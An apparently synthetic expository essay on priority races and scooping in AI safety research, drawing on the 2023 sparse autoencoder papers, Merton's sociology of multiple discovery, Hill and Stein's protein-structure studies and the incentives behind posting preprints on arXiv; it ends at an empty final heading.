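# Priority races and the fear of being scooped in AI safety research

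## Priority, scooping and how AI safety results are published

In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) described a way to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can understand. On 4 October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, described essentially the same method, applied to a different model.

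AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Since 2022, its faster-moving branches have produced several pairs of papers in which two teams reached the same result separately, some only days apart. Such pairs raise the old question of who deserves the credit, and the practical question of whether the second team wasted months of work or made the result more valuable by reaching it independently.

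*Priority* is the credit that goes to whoever makes a result public first. To *scoop* a team is to publish its result before it does, usually without any theft. Two or more groups are in a *priority race* when they are working on the same result and each stands to gain by publishing first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the words in this sense and finds that scooped teams in structural biology received 21 percent fewer citations. *Multiple discovery* is a wider term for any case in which separate groups make the same finding at about the same time, whether or not they knew they were racing.

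Two papers are *concurrent work* if they are so close in date that neither team could reasonably have built on the other, and conferences turn this judgement into a fixed time limit. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, sets the limit at two months. Authors who submitted by its deadline of 24 September 2025 did not have to compare their work with papers that had come out at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July, or with work that existed only as a *preprint* (a paper made public before peer review), apparently however old the preprint was. Researchers in natural language processing have used a three-month limit, and a speaker in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which is written as a dialogue, complains that reviewers seem to ignore it. These rules only limit what a reviewer may demand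 and don't determine which of two papers people later remember and cite.

### Race, coincidence or copying

Two similar papers can appear a few weeks apart for different reasons. The teams may have known of each other and hurried to publish, they may have started separately from the same published idea, or one team may have taken the idea from the other.

Two teams can be in a priority race without knowing it, but knowing changes what they do. A team that has heard of a rival can drop an experiment to publish sooner. Without that knowledge, it can act only on a general suspicion that someone else is doing the same work. There is some basis for this suspicion. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of preprinting in computing, one researcher remarked that everything now comes down to deep learning, so people have similar thoughts all the time.

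The 2023 pair shows how far a shared starting point can go towards explaining a coincidence. A year earlier Anthropic researchers had published a paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which they listed three strategies for untangling a model's activity. One of the three was dictionary learning, the family of methods to which both 2023 papers belong. Bricken and colleagues credit outside researchers with having "independently investigated" the approach in response to that paper, and they name the Cunningham manuscript as the culmination of that work. Both teams also cite the same interim report by Lee Sharkey and others, and Sharkey is himself a co-author of the Cunningham paper. With that much common ground, nobody needs a race or a theft to explain the timing. (It does not rule out a race, of course. By October the Anthropic team plainly knew of the other manuscript, since they cite it.)

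Copying is hard to prove or rule out. Reviewers read papers months before most other people do, so conferences forbid them to exploit what they read. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, bars reviewers from using ideas, code or results from a submission until these are public and the author has given permission or a suitable licence. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has much the same rule. These rules don't cover talks, visits or conversations over lunch. It can also be unclear what counts as copying. In an example from mathematics, a respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) described showing work in progress to a visiting graduate student, who afterwards sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The student had taken the problem from the meeting but not the solution, so whether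 this was copying depends on how much one thinks finding the problem contributes to a result.

Close release dates alone cannot show which of these things happened. Better evidence would be a dated draft, a code repository's history, a public progress report from before the other paper came out, or a plain statement from the teams about what they knew and when, though such a statement would come from people with an interest in the answer.

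### Where results appear, and how long it takes

Much AI safety research is never published in a journal. Researchers post a large part of it on arXiv, a free online archive without peer review, where a new paper usually appears within a few days of submission. The date on the page serves as evidence of priority. One researcher in *Everyone Else Does It* spoke of "putting a time stamp on the idea."

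Blog posts are faster still, because they appear as soon as the author submits them. LessWrong is a public discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is a related site, with restricted membership, for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Two of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 wanted the field to have more contact with universities, since a large share of its research appears only on these two sites. Publishing only there saves the time needed to fit a paper to academic conventions. It also means less peer review and, on average, weaker work. Two interviewees are weak evidence for the size of that share, but even a modest share matters for priority, because a result may have been in a forum post for months before anyone wrote the paper.

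AI companies also publish on their own websites, as Anthropic did with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Such papers don't need an outside reviewer's approval, and the company chooses the publication date. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and arXiv for work on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, of which 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Their method could not detect unpublished research, and they give several reasons why a company might not publish, including commercial advantage and the effort of writing a paper. They consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, but an outside team still cannot tell whether a company already has the same result in an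 internal document.

Conferences are the slow way to publish. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS took full papers until 6 May and set its decisions for 24 September, 141 days later. ICML took about three months from assigning papers to reviewers at the end of January to issuing decisions on 30 April. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, take about a month. NeurIPS suggested that they set a submission date of 29 August and required decisions by 29 September. Part of the delay comes from the number of papers. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, more than four per reviewer. An author whose paper is rejected must start again at the next conference, so the process can take a year or more.

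These delays can obscure which paper came first. The Cunningham preprint of September 2023 appeared at ICLR in May 2024 under the same title but with a different first author, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a 2024 work and the Anthropic paper as a 2023 work, so a reader who went by those dates would get their order backwards.

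### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Most of the cases that follow concern two techniques that work on a language model's *activations*. These are the long lists of numbers that the model makes from text and transforms layer by layer to predict the next word.

Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time works badly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction (a particular mixture of neurons), with little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

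A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a *latent* (both 2023 papers use the word "feature"), and ideally it stands for one concept. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ goes through two steps:

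$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}.$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary's directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $\mathbf{c}$ gives the strength of each latent, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

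$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1.$$

The left term penalises bad reconstruction. The right term adds up the strengths of the latents, which penalises using many of them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with learned offsets of −4, −4 and 0. The dot products of the activation with these directions are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the offsets and applying the ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 5, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. The sum 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is also exact, but it uses two latents with a total strength of 7 instead of one with a strength of 5, so the penalty is higher and training favours the single latent. Reconstruction is rarely perfect. Given (3.1, 3.9), the same network returns about (2.99, 3.98), a squared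 error of roughly 0.02.

The *L0* is the number of latents active at once, here 1, and the *reconstruction error* is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Researchers have usually compared SAE designs on these two scores. Neither directly measures whether a latent means anything to a person, and Bricken and colleagues report that they spent some time looking for a single satisfactory measure of success and did not find one.

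Real dictionaries are much larger. The Anthropic team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined is active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the model's activations reduced the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other, as one would hope if it detects possessives and contractions.

A *steering vector* is simpler. It is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model is running to change its behaviour. One common recipe uses two sets of prompts. If the activations at a certain layer average (2, 5) over a set of cheerful prompts and (2, 1) over a set of gloomy ones, the difference, (0, 4), is a candidate direction for cheerfulness. When the model's activation is later (1, 2), adding half of the vector makes it (1, 4), and if the direction is a good one, the text becomes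 more cheerful. The multiple matters a great deal, and researchers normally try several. The direction of an SAE latent can also serve as a steering vector. But the recipe above requires the researcher to name the concept in advance, whereas an SAE produces thousands of directions that somebody must then interpret.

### Why several teams arrive at once

These subfields have several traits that should make simultaneous results common. The evidence for these traits is uneven, and some of what follows is conjecture.

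The community is small and closely connected. Nearly thirty people from more than fifteen companies, universities and non-profit groups wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They included Lee Sharkey, from the Cunningham paper, and Joshua Batson, from the Anthropic one, so members of both 2023 teams were writing together within a year and a half. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 experts thought the field too insular, and four thought its members do too little independent thinking, with some too ready to adopt the views of a few leading figures. Those complaints were mostly about views of AI risk. The interviews do not establish that people who read the same posts also pick the same experiments, though that is a natural guess.

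Researchers also publish lists of open problems. *Toy Models of Superposition* contained one, and Sharkey and colleagues later produced another that ranges from the foundations of the methods to their use in policy. A long list could spread researchers out if each reader chooses a different problem. It probably draws them together when one problem looks much more tractable than the rest, as dictionary learning did in 2023. Some mathematicians already treat a published problem as one they could be scooped on. A respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* was unsure what was still safe to work on apart from questions they had come up with themselves and nobody had written down, and feared that someone with an AI system would solve even those all at once.

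Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and they released their code. Other researchers could therefore start from the same model and nearly the same software. Delaney and colleagues similarly observe that improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models, which academics often cannot access.

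Small models also make experiments shorter. For one set of tests, the Cunningham team trained its dictionaries on about 7 million activations, compared with the 8 billion data points Anthropic used. The advice for newcomers to interpretability is to start with projects of one to five days. Shorter projects bring finishing dates closer together. If two teams start on the same day and each may finish up to 20 percent early or late, they could finish two years apart on a five-year project, but at most four weeks apart on a ten-week one. Papers finished that close together look like the product of a race even if neither team had heard of the other.

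Some research projects also start at the same time. MATS, a mentoring programme in which newcomers spend several months on a research project under an experienced supervisor, takes people in cohorts, so many projects begin and end together. Hoagy Cunningham listed MATS as one of his affiliations on the 2023 preprint. Supervisors who follow one another's work probably sometimes assign closely related questions, but we can only guess how often. Conference deadlines may also make projects end at the same time, because otherwise unconnected teams finish their papers in the same week.

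Finally, teams often don't know what other teams are working on. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what the companies are likely to work on may pay for the same research twice, and researchers choosing a project must face the same risk of duplication. Fear of scooping could make this worse. Two respondents in the mathematics collection had become reluctant to share unfinished work, including one whose research AI had not yet affected. If AI safety researchers react the same way, they will probably duplicate each other's work more often, because they won't know which problems other teams have already taken on.

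## Racing to publish first in other sciences, 1957 to 2025

Scientists raced to publish ahead of their rivals long before AI safety was a field. The best-known explanation comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who argued in a 1957 paper on priority that once a result is public, anyone may use it, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition for having discovered it. Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* opens with Merton's remark that property rights in science amount to this recognition. Because it goes mainly to whoever publishes first, a scientist who arrives second with the same result may have little to show for the work.

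Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought this arrangement led scientists to conceal their work in its early stages, quarrel over who was first, and publish prematurely so that they could claim priority later. He considered such behaviour a normal response to the "pathogenic emphasis upon originality" in science as an institution, rather than a sign of bad character.

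Merton drew his evidence from history, much of it from the letters and biographies of famous scientists. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, complained that Isaac Newton had promised not to share Flamsteed's observations of the moon without permission, then gave them to Edmond Halley, who printed them. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones had written that the subject bored him. As early as 1828, followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon complained that a scientist who fears a competitor has to hide and to rush alone through work that needs deliberation and help.

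Such cases show that the worry is old and that eminent people had it. They don't show how common it was, because bitter disputes are more likely than amicable races to leave letters behind. Nor do they show that hurrying made the science worse, though some scientists believed it did. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, the companion paper to *Scooped!*, quote Charles Darwin's complaint that naming a species after its first discoverer rewarded "hasty and careless work."

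Scholars had collected cases of multiple discovery before Merton (William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 in 1922), but he went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," even those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. On this view, once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at a problem, somebody will probably solve it, and a genius is a person whose discoveries would otherwise have taken many less gifted scientists to make.

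It is hard to see what could refute the claim in its strongest form. If only one person made a discovery, a defender can always reply that the others would have got there later, or that they stopped work when they heard the news. Merton also conceded that we usually know who solved a problem and not who tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely. But the weaker claim, that a scientist with a timely idea should expect company, has a great deal of history behind it. (Merton also denied that this kind of duplication is always wasteful.)

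### What the second team loses

When other scientists are likely to be working on the same problem, waiting to publish is risky, and the size of the risk depends on how much the scientist who publishes second loses. Merton had no measure of that loss, and neither did the surveys that followed. In one that Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists reported that they had been scooped at least once, and one-third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped in their current work.

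Measuring the loss from being scooped requires pairs of teams that did the same work at the same time, including teams whose papers never came out. Hill and Stein found such pairs in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require researchers to upload a structure to the PDB before they publish the paper. The PDB keeps the structure hidden until about the day of publication, usually two to six months after the upload.

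Hill and Stein used these two dates to identify races after the fact. They counted a race whenever two or more teams independently deposited structures of the same molecule before any of them became public. The team whose structure came out first was the winner. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their data, or about 5 percent.

This design is strong because both teams had already finished. The losing team would have published first if its rival had not existed, and it could not have copied a structure it had never seen. The outcome was not strictly random, but it was hard to predict, and unknown laboratories sometimes beat famous ones. Hill and Stein also controlled for differences between the teams.

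Being scooped reduced the rewards for a project but did not eliminate them. Scooped projects were 2.6 percent less likely to be published, and their papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, which gave it 44 percent of the pair's total. Economists who model such races have often assumed that the loser gets nothing.

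Most of the citation loss came from where the papers were published. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the difference in citations shrank to 4 percent. Editors and reviewers therefore seem to have imposed most of the penalty because they preferred novel results, and readers added little. Top journals almost never accepted a paper that had been scooped before it was submitted.

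Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6 percent less likely to be still depositing structures. Their later work received 20 percent fewer citations overall, with a drop of 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. When a well-known laboratory raced a little-known one, it took 65 percent of the pair's citations if it won and 54 percent if it lost.

These figures apply to teams that had completed their work. A team that abandons its project on hearing of a rival's paper never deposits a structure, and its loss could be total. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their experimental data but not yet deposited a structure when the rival published. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to go from data collection to deposit than teams that were scooped after depositing. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, which won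 back part of the credit they would otherwise have lost.

Scientists themselves expect much worse. Hill and Stein put a hypothetical case to 822 corresponding authors of papers linked to the PDB, and the answers were gloomier than the record on every count:

| | What the scientists expected | What the PDB data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
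| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

The chance of losing the race multiplied by the share of citations lost gives the expected loss, a rough measure of how much there is to fear at this stage. It is about 16 percent of a paper's citations by the scientists' own estimates and about 0.6 percent by the PDB figures. The hypothetical case did not match the average race exactly, but Hill and Stein also compared the estimates with only the races most like it and still found the scientists too pessimistic. This matters because people decide when to publish based on what they expect.

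### How fear shortens a project

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model that decision with two equally able scientists who have the same idea at about the same time. Each first decides how much to invest in starting the project, for instance by writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a protein crystal. An investment of $I$ succeeds with probability $g(I)$, which rises with $I$, but more and more slowly.

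A scientist who succeeds then chooses the *maturation time* $m$, how long to keep improving the work before publishing it. Quality, $Q(m)$, also rises ever more slowly and approaches 1. The project's potential, $P$, is its value if executed perfectly. A long-standing puzzle or a protein that matters for drug design has a high $P$. The finished work is worth $P \times Q(m)$, discounted at a rate $r$ for the time it takes. Whoever finishes first receives a share $\theta_1$ of the value of their own work, and whoever finishes second receives a share $\theta_2$ of the value of theirs, where $\theta_2$ is no larger than $\theta_1$ and may be much smaller.

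Neither scientist knows when the other began, or even whether the other managed to begin. Each believes that any start within a certain interval before or after their own is equally likely. Since nobody can see a rival pulling ahead, nobody gives up or relaxes. If $\pi$ is the chance of finishing first, each chooses the $m$ that makes this expression largest:

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\bigl[\pi\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\theta_2\bigr].$$

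More time raises $Q(m)$ but lowers both the discount factor and $\pi$. The two scientists are alike, so in equilibrium they choose the same $m$, which is shorter than either would choose without a rival. This time gets shorter if the gap between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ widens, if rivals tend to start closer together, or if a rival is more likely to have entered.

Each scientist decides how much to invest before the later stage, but with that stage in mind. They invest until a little more money or effort would outweigh what it adds to the expected payoff. A high-potential project has a larger payoff, so both scientists invest more and are more likely to enter.

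This is why the most promising projects are the most rushed. A high $P$ attracts rivals, which makes waiting riskier, so both scientists publish sooner and do worse work. Potential has no direct effect on the choice of $m$, because doubling $P$ doubles the payoff of publishing at any date and leaves the best date unchanged. Unpromising projects avoid this pressure because their authors can reasonably assume that nobody else is working on them.

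A simplified example, which is not Hill and Stein's, gives an idea of how much depends on the share left to the second team. Suppose a team's payoff is

$$e^{-0.05m} \times (1-e^{-m/3}) \times \bigl(s+(1-s)\,e^{-hm}\bigr),$$

with $m$ in months. The first factor means that each month of delay costs about 5 percent. The second is quality, which reaches 0.63 after three months and 0.86 after six. In the third, $h$ is the monthly chance that a rival finishes, $e^{-hm}$ is the chance that no rival has finished by month $m$, and $s$ is the share of the credit left to whoever comes second.

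With no rival, the third factor is 1, and the team would get a payoff of 0.54 by publishing after either three or twelve months. The payoff would be highest, at 0.64, if the team published after about 6.1 months. The table gives the best publication date under several other assumptions.

| Monthly chance that a rival finishes ($h$) | Share left to the second team ($s$) | Best time to publish (months) | Quality |
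|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | any | 6.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 5.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.57 |

The 21 percent citation loss in the PDB data corresponds to a share of 0.79. A team that knows this figure publishes only 0.6 months earlier than it would without a rival. A team that believes the winner takes everything stops after 3.5 months, which is 2.6 months early, and about 2 of those months are due to the mistaken belief. The surveyed scientists were not quite so pessimistic. Their expected loss of 59 percent corresponds to a share of 0.41, and a team expecting that loss would stop after about 4.4 months.

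The mistake also harms the team that makes it. If the true share is 0.79, publishing after 3.5 months yields about 7 percent less than waiting until 5.5. The number of rivals has surprisingly little effect on the best publication date as long as the second team keeps most of the credit. Doubling the monthly chance that a rival finishes makes that date only a few days earlier when $s$ is 0.79, but a month earlier when $s$ is zero.

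The example leaves out the rival's reaction. In Hill and Stein's model, each scientist hurries because they expect the other to hurry, so the effect of a given fear could well be larger than in the table. Citations may also be the wrong measure of $s$. If a team is competing for a single job or prize, second place may be worth close to nothing, and then hurrying is not a mistake from the team's point of view.

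### The test on protein structures

Structural biology suited the test because more time spent on the work improves its quality, and outsiders can check that quality. Most researchers in the field use X-ray crystallography. They grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern of spots. With more time, they can adjust the temperature or acidity to grow better crystals and keep improving the model's fit, but at some point they have to decide that the model is good enough.

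The PDB scores every such structure. One score is the resolution, the smallest distance between layers of the crystal visible in the data, where a lower number means a sharper picture. Hill and Stein combined three scores into one index of quality. Researchers cannot inflate their own scores, because PDB software calculates or independently checks all three, and in 2014 the PDB ran the same checks on its older structures. The index also does not measure how interesting a protein is, whereas a citation count would have mixed the quality of the work with the importance of the topic and the fame of the author.

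They needed a separate measure of potential, based on what a scientist could know before starting. They used facts such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how many citations a structure would receive.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. High-potential structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, an increase of 60 percent. Their teams finished more than two months sooner and produced structures about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. All three differences are in the direction the model implies.

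Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve, so their structures would be worse even if nobody hurried. Hill and Stein controlled for complexity as well as they could, and the results barely changed. But such controls only cover the kinds of difficulty that somebody has recorded.

Their better answer uses structural-genomics groups, whose scientists care less about being first. Governments fund these groups to deposit a wide variety of protein structures, so that other researchers have a fuller picture of the shapes proteins can take. Only about 20 percent of the groups' structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty fully explained the decline in quality, quality should fall with potential as steeply in these groups as elsewhere. It fell less steeply, which suggests that competition accounts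 for at least part of the decline.

This comparison assumes that promising proteins are harder than unpromising ones by the same amount for both kinds of team. That may not be quite true, because structural-genomics groups choose proteins for coverage, while other scientists choose them for other reasons. Still, it is hard to think of a better comparison in existing data, because few fields have a large group of professionals who do the same work with much less interest in the credit.

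Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields. When they randomly varied how promising a hypothetical project looked, respondents expected more competition for the more promising projects. When they varied the amount of competition instead, respondents who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Answers about a hypothetical project are weaker evidence than behavior on a real one. But the difficulty of the project cannot explain these answers, because Hill and Stein varied the competition at random. The results also do not depend on anything peculiar to proteins.

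Other teams later deposited new versions of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the missing quality, but the repeat work was expensive. Improving a protein structure almost always requires an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time. Hill and Stein estimate that since the PDB began in 1971, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on repairing work that racing had spoiled. Assuming a wider range of costs per structure, they estimate between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

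At $120,000 each, the narrower range corresponds to between 19,000 and 55,000 extra experiments, in an archive that held nearly 150,000 structures at the end of the study period. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that structural-genomics groups behave as other scientists would if nobody cared about priority. A full accounting would also subtract the benefit of having a usable structure two months sooner, which could be considerable for a protein that other people need urgently.

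### Smaller samples and better second prizes

In many fields, a hurried researcher can save time by collecting less data. Hill and Stein describe a related model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in which researchers choose their sample size. Larger samples take longer, so stronger competition leads to smaller samples and less reliable results. An average over 25 subjects, for example, has twice the random error of an average over 100, so a team that stops at a quarter of its planned sample is much more likely to publish a result that is noise.

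In both models, the remedy is to make second place worth more. Some journals already consider scooped manuscripts for a grace period after a rival's paper appears. Journal policy is a sensible place to intervene if, as Hill and Stein found, most of the citation penalty comes from the journal in which the paper ends up. In the example above, moving from winner-takes-all to a share of 0.79 adds two months to the project.

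A grace period only slows people down if they know about it and trust it, however. The surveyed scientists already had much less to fear than they thought. Hill and Stein suggest that better information about how races really end might relieve some of the anxiety, and it would cost far less than most reforms. (Nobody seems to have tried it, and a scientist who has just lost a race may not find the averages very consoling.)

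Sharing the credit equally would remove the reason to race, but racing has benefits. The prospect of priority makes people work hard on difficult problems and disclose their results promptly, and other researchers cannot build on a structure that hasn't been published. Neither of Hill and Stein's papers establishes what split of the credit would be best. Their findings imply that researchers behave as though the split were much more unequal than it is, so at least some of the haste could be removed without changing the rewards.

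### What carries over to AI safety

Hill and Stein's model applies beyond proteins to any field where rivals can't see one another's progress, whoever finishes first gets more credit, and spending more time improves the work. AI safety research meets all three conditions to some degree, so one should expect the most hurried work on the questions that everybody agrees are the most promising. Researchers might test on fewer prompts or on a single model, or do only one training run where several would have shown how much the result varies by chance.

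The penalty for coming second may be smaller in AI safety research than in structural biology. A protein has one right structure, so two teams that solve it correctly produce nearly the same result. Two teams with the same interpretability method can apply it to different models and report different tests, as the Cunningham and Bricken teams did in 2023, and a reader may have good reason to cite both. Hill and Stein make a similar point about economics, where they think the penalty may also be smaller than in structural biology. They add, however, that a second paper in an experimental field may get some attention as a replication, which would not happen in pure mathematics. AI safety research is largely experimental, so this could reduce the penalty there too.

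A more serious obstacle is that interpretability papers have no objective quality score. A sparse autoencoder's L0 and reconstruction error don't establish that its latents mean anything, so nobody can rank a few hundred papers by quality and check whether the hurried ones are worse. A crystallographer can see from the resolution that a structure needs redoing, but a reader of an interpretability paper may have to repeat much of the work to find out.

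Machine-learning researchers routinely post preprints, whereas 80 percent of structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated one. Competing papers in machine learning are therefore less likely to sit finished but unseen for months, as they did in the PDB races. But an AI safety team that hears of a rival can post its own draft the same evening, while a crystallographer has to wait for the journal and so has to decide earlier to cut the work short.

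Editors also have less influence in AI safety. In structural biology, their decisions accounted for most of the 21 percent citation loss, leaving a 4 percent loss among papers in the same journal. No editor can reject a forum post or a paper on a company's own website for lack of novelty, so the penalty for such work may be closer to 4 percent than 21. This is a guess, because conference reviewers can still reject a paper as unoriginal, and readers without journal names to go by may rely more on who was first.

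They may also rely more on who is famous. The advantage that well-known laboratories had in the PDB data seems likely to carry over to a field where a few large companies publish alongside students and independent researchers. If a company and an unknown team posted the same result a week apart, the company might get most of the citations whichever came first. Unknown teams would then have more to fear from being scooped, and less to gain from publishing first, than the average figures suggest.

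Improving on hurried work should be much easier in AI safety, at least for small models. A better protein structure usually requires growing new crystals, whereas someone with the code and some computing time may be able to improve on a hurried sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M within days. This makes an early, rough release easier to defend than in structural biology. It is harder to defend for work on a company's largest models, because outsiders usually have no access to the models' activations, so only the company can redo the experiment.

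## Why machine-learning researchers post early, and often unfinished, 2017 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers usually settle priority by the date on a preprint. Posting one makes a team much safer from being scooped, so teams that haven't posted have a reason to hurry.

### The date as insurance

arXiv keeps every version of a paper, each with its own date. Once a team has posted an idea, a rival who publishes it later cannot remove the earlier date. Submitting to a conference gives much less protection. If NeurIPS rejects a paper, the paper stays hidden unless its authors choose to reveal it within two weeks of the decision. NeurIPS allows preprints of papers under review partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint."

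*ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone* (Mishkin, Tabb and Matas, 2020) argues that researchers should be free to post a paper before sending it to a conference. Review is so random, in their view, that a good paper may need several attempts, and meanwhile somebody else may have the same idea. They simulated this process 10,000 times, with a 20 percent chance of acceptance at each attempt and some chance after each rejection that another researcher would submit a similar idea. The original author kept resubmitting until a conference accepted either that paper or the rival's.

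A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose at most one rival appears, both papers have a 20 percent chance in each round, and the original team is safe if the conference accepts both papers at once. Once there is a rival, each round gives the original team a 20 percent chance of acceptance, and there is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent chance that only the rival gets in. The rival therefore wins 16 out of every 36 such contests, or 4/9. If $p$ is the chance that a rival appears after a rejection, the overall chance of being scooped is

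$$\frac{0.8p}{0.2+0.8p}\times\frac{4}{9}.$$

This comes to 13 percent when $p$ is 0.1, 22 percent when it is 0.25 and 30 percent when it is 0.5. The result depends heavily on the odds of acceptance. If both papers had an even chance in each round, a $p$ of 0.25 would give only 7 percent. So the danger is greatest for papers that reviewers tend to reject. These include weak papers but also, as Mishkin and colleagues point out, good papers by newcomers who don't yet know how to write for the field.

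Their main example concerns an activation function, the simple rule that a network applies to each neuron's input. (The ReLU in a sparse autoencoder is one.) In June 2016 Dan Hendrycks, who later became director of the Center for AI Safety, and Kevin Gimpel posted a preprint that included a smoother rule called SiLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the activation function SiLU in a 2016 preprint, which ICLR rejected. In 2017 a team at Google Brain proposed the same function under the name Swish, and it became popular while hardly anyone noticed SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel could use their preprint to show that they had been first, and the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow now list the function as SiLU.

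Advocates chose that case, so readers could easily overestimate how often a posting date helps an author. Mishkin and colleagues also cite a finding that papers posted before acceptance received 65 percent more citations in the following year than papers posted afterwards. Some of that gap may exist because authors post their best work sooner. The main drawback they concede is that reviewers may find a preprint and learn who wrote it, which tends to help well-known authors. They estimate that this shifts the acceptance rate by a few percentage points, far less than luck does.

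### Why the same date makes rivals hurry

If a preprint is enough to claim priority, the race ends when the first team posts one. A slower team can no longer hope that its rival will spend a year in review. This can push both teams into releasing work too soon.

In this example, two teams have drafted the same result, and each can post now or spend a few more months on tests. A complete paper is worth 100 points of credit and a draft is worth 80. The team that posts second gets only a share of its paper's value. If both post at the same time, each has an even chance of being counted as first. The table gives a team's average credit for two shares: the 79 percent that Hill and Stein measured in structural biology, and the 41 percent that the scientists they surveyed expected.

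| Share the second team keeps | This team's choice | Rival waits | Rival posts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Wait | 89.5 | 79.0 |
| 79% | Post now | 80.0 | 71.6 |
| 41% | Wait | 70.5 | 41.0 |
| 41% | Post now | 80.0 | 56.4 |

Whatever its rival does, a team does better by waiting if the share is 79 percent, and by posting now if it is 41 percent. At 41 percent, both teams therefore post drafts and get 56.4 points each, though they would have had 70.5 each if both had waited. An exaggerated fear of coming second is enough to cause this if both teams have it.

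The example assumes that a posted draft is never improved, but arXiv lets authors replace a paper and keep the original date. Suppose a team can post now, run the missing tests afterwards and end up with a paper worth 95 points. Posting now then yields 95 points against a rival who waits and 85 against one who posts, so it is the better choice even when the second team keeps 79 percent. Early posting also does much less harm, because the paper can keep maturing after release. But authors may not run the missing tests, since they have less reason to once the date is secure, and readers of the latest version have to check the version history to see how much was in the first.

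### What researchers say about preprinting

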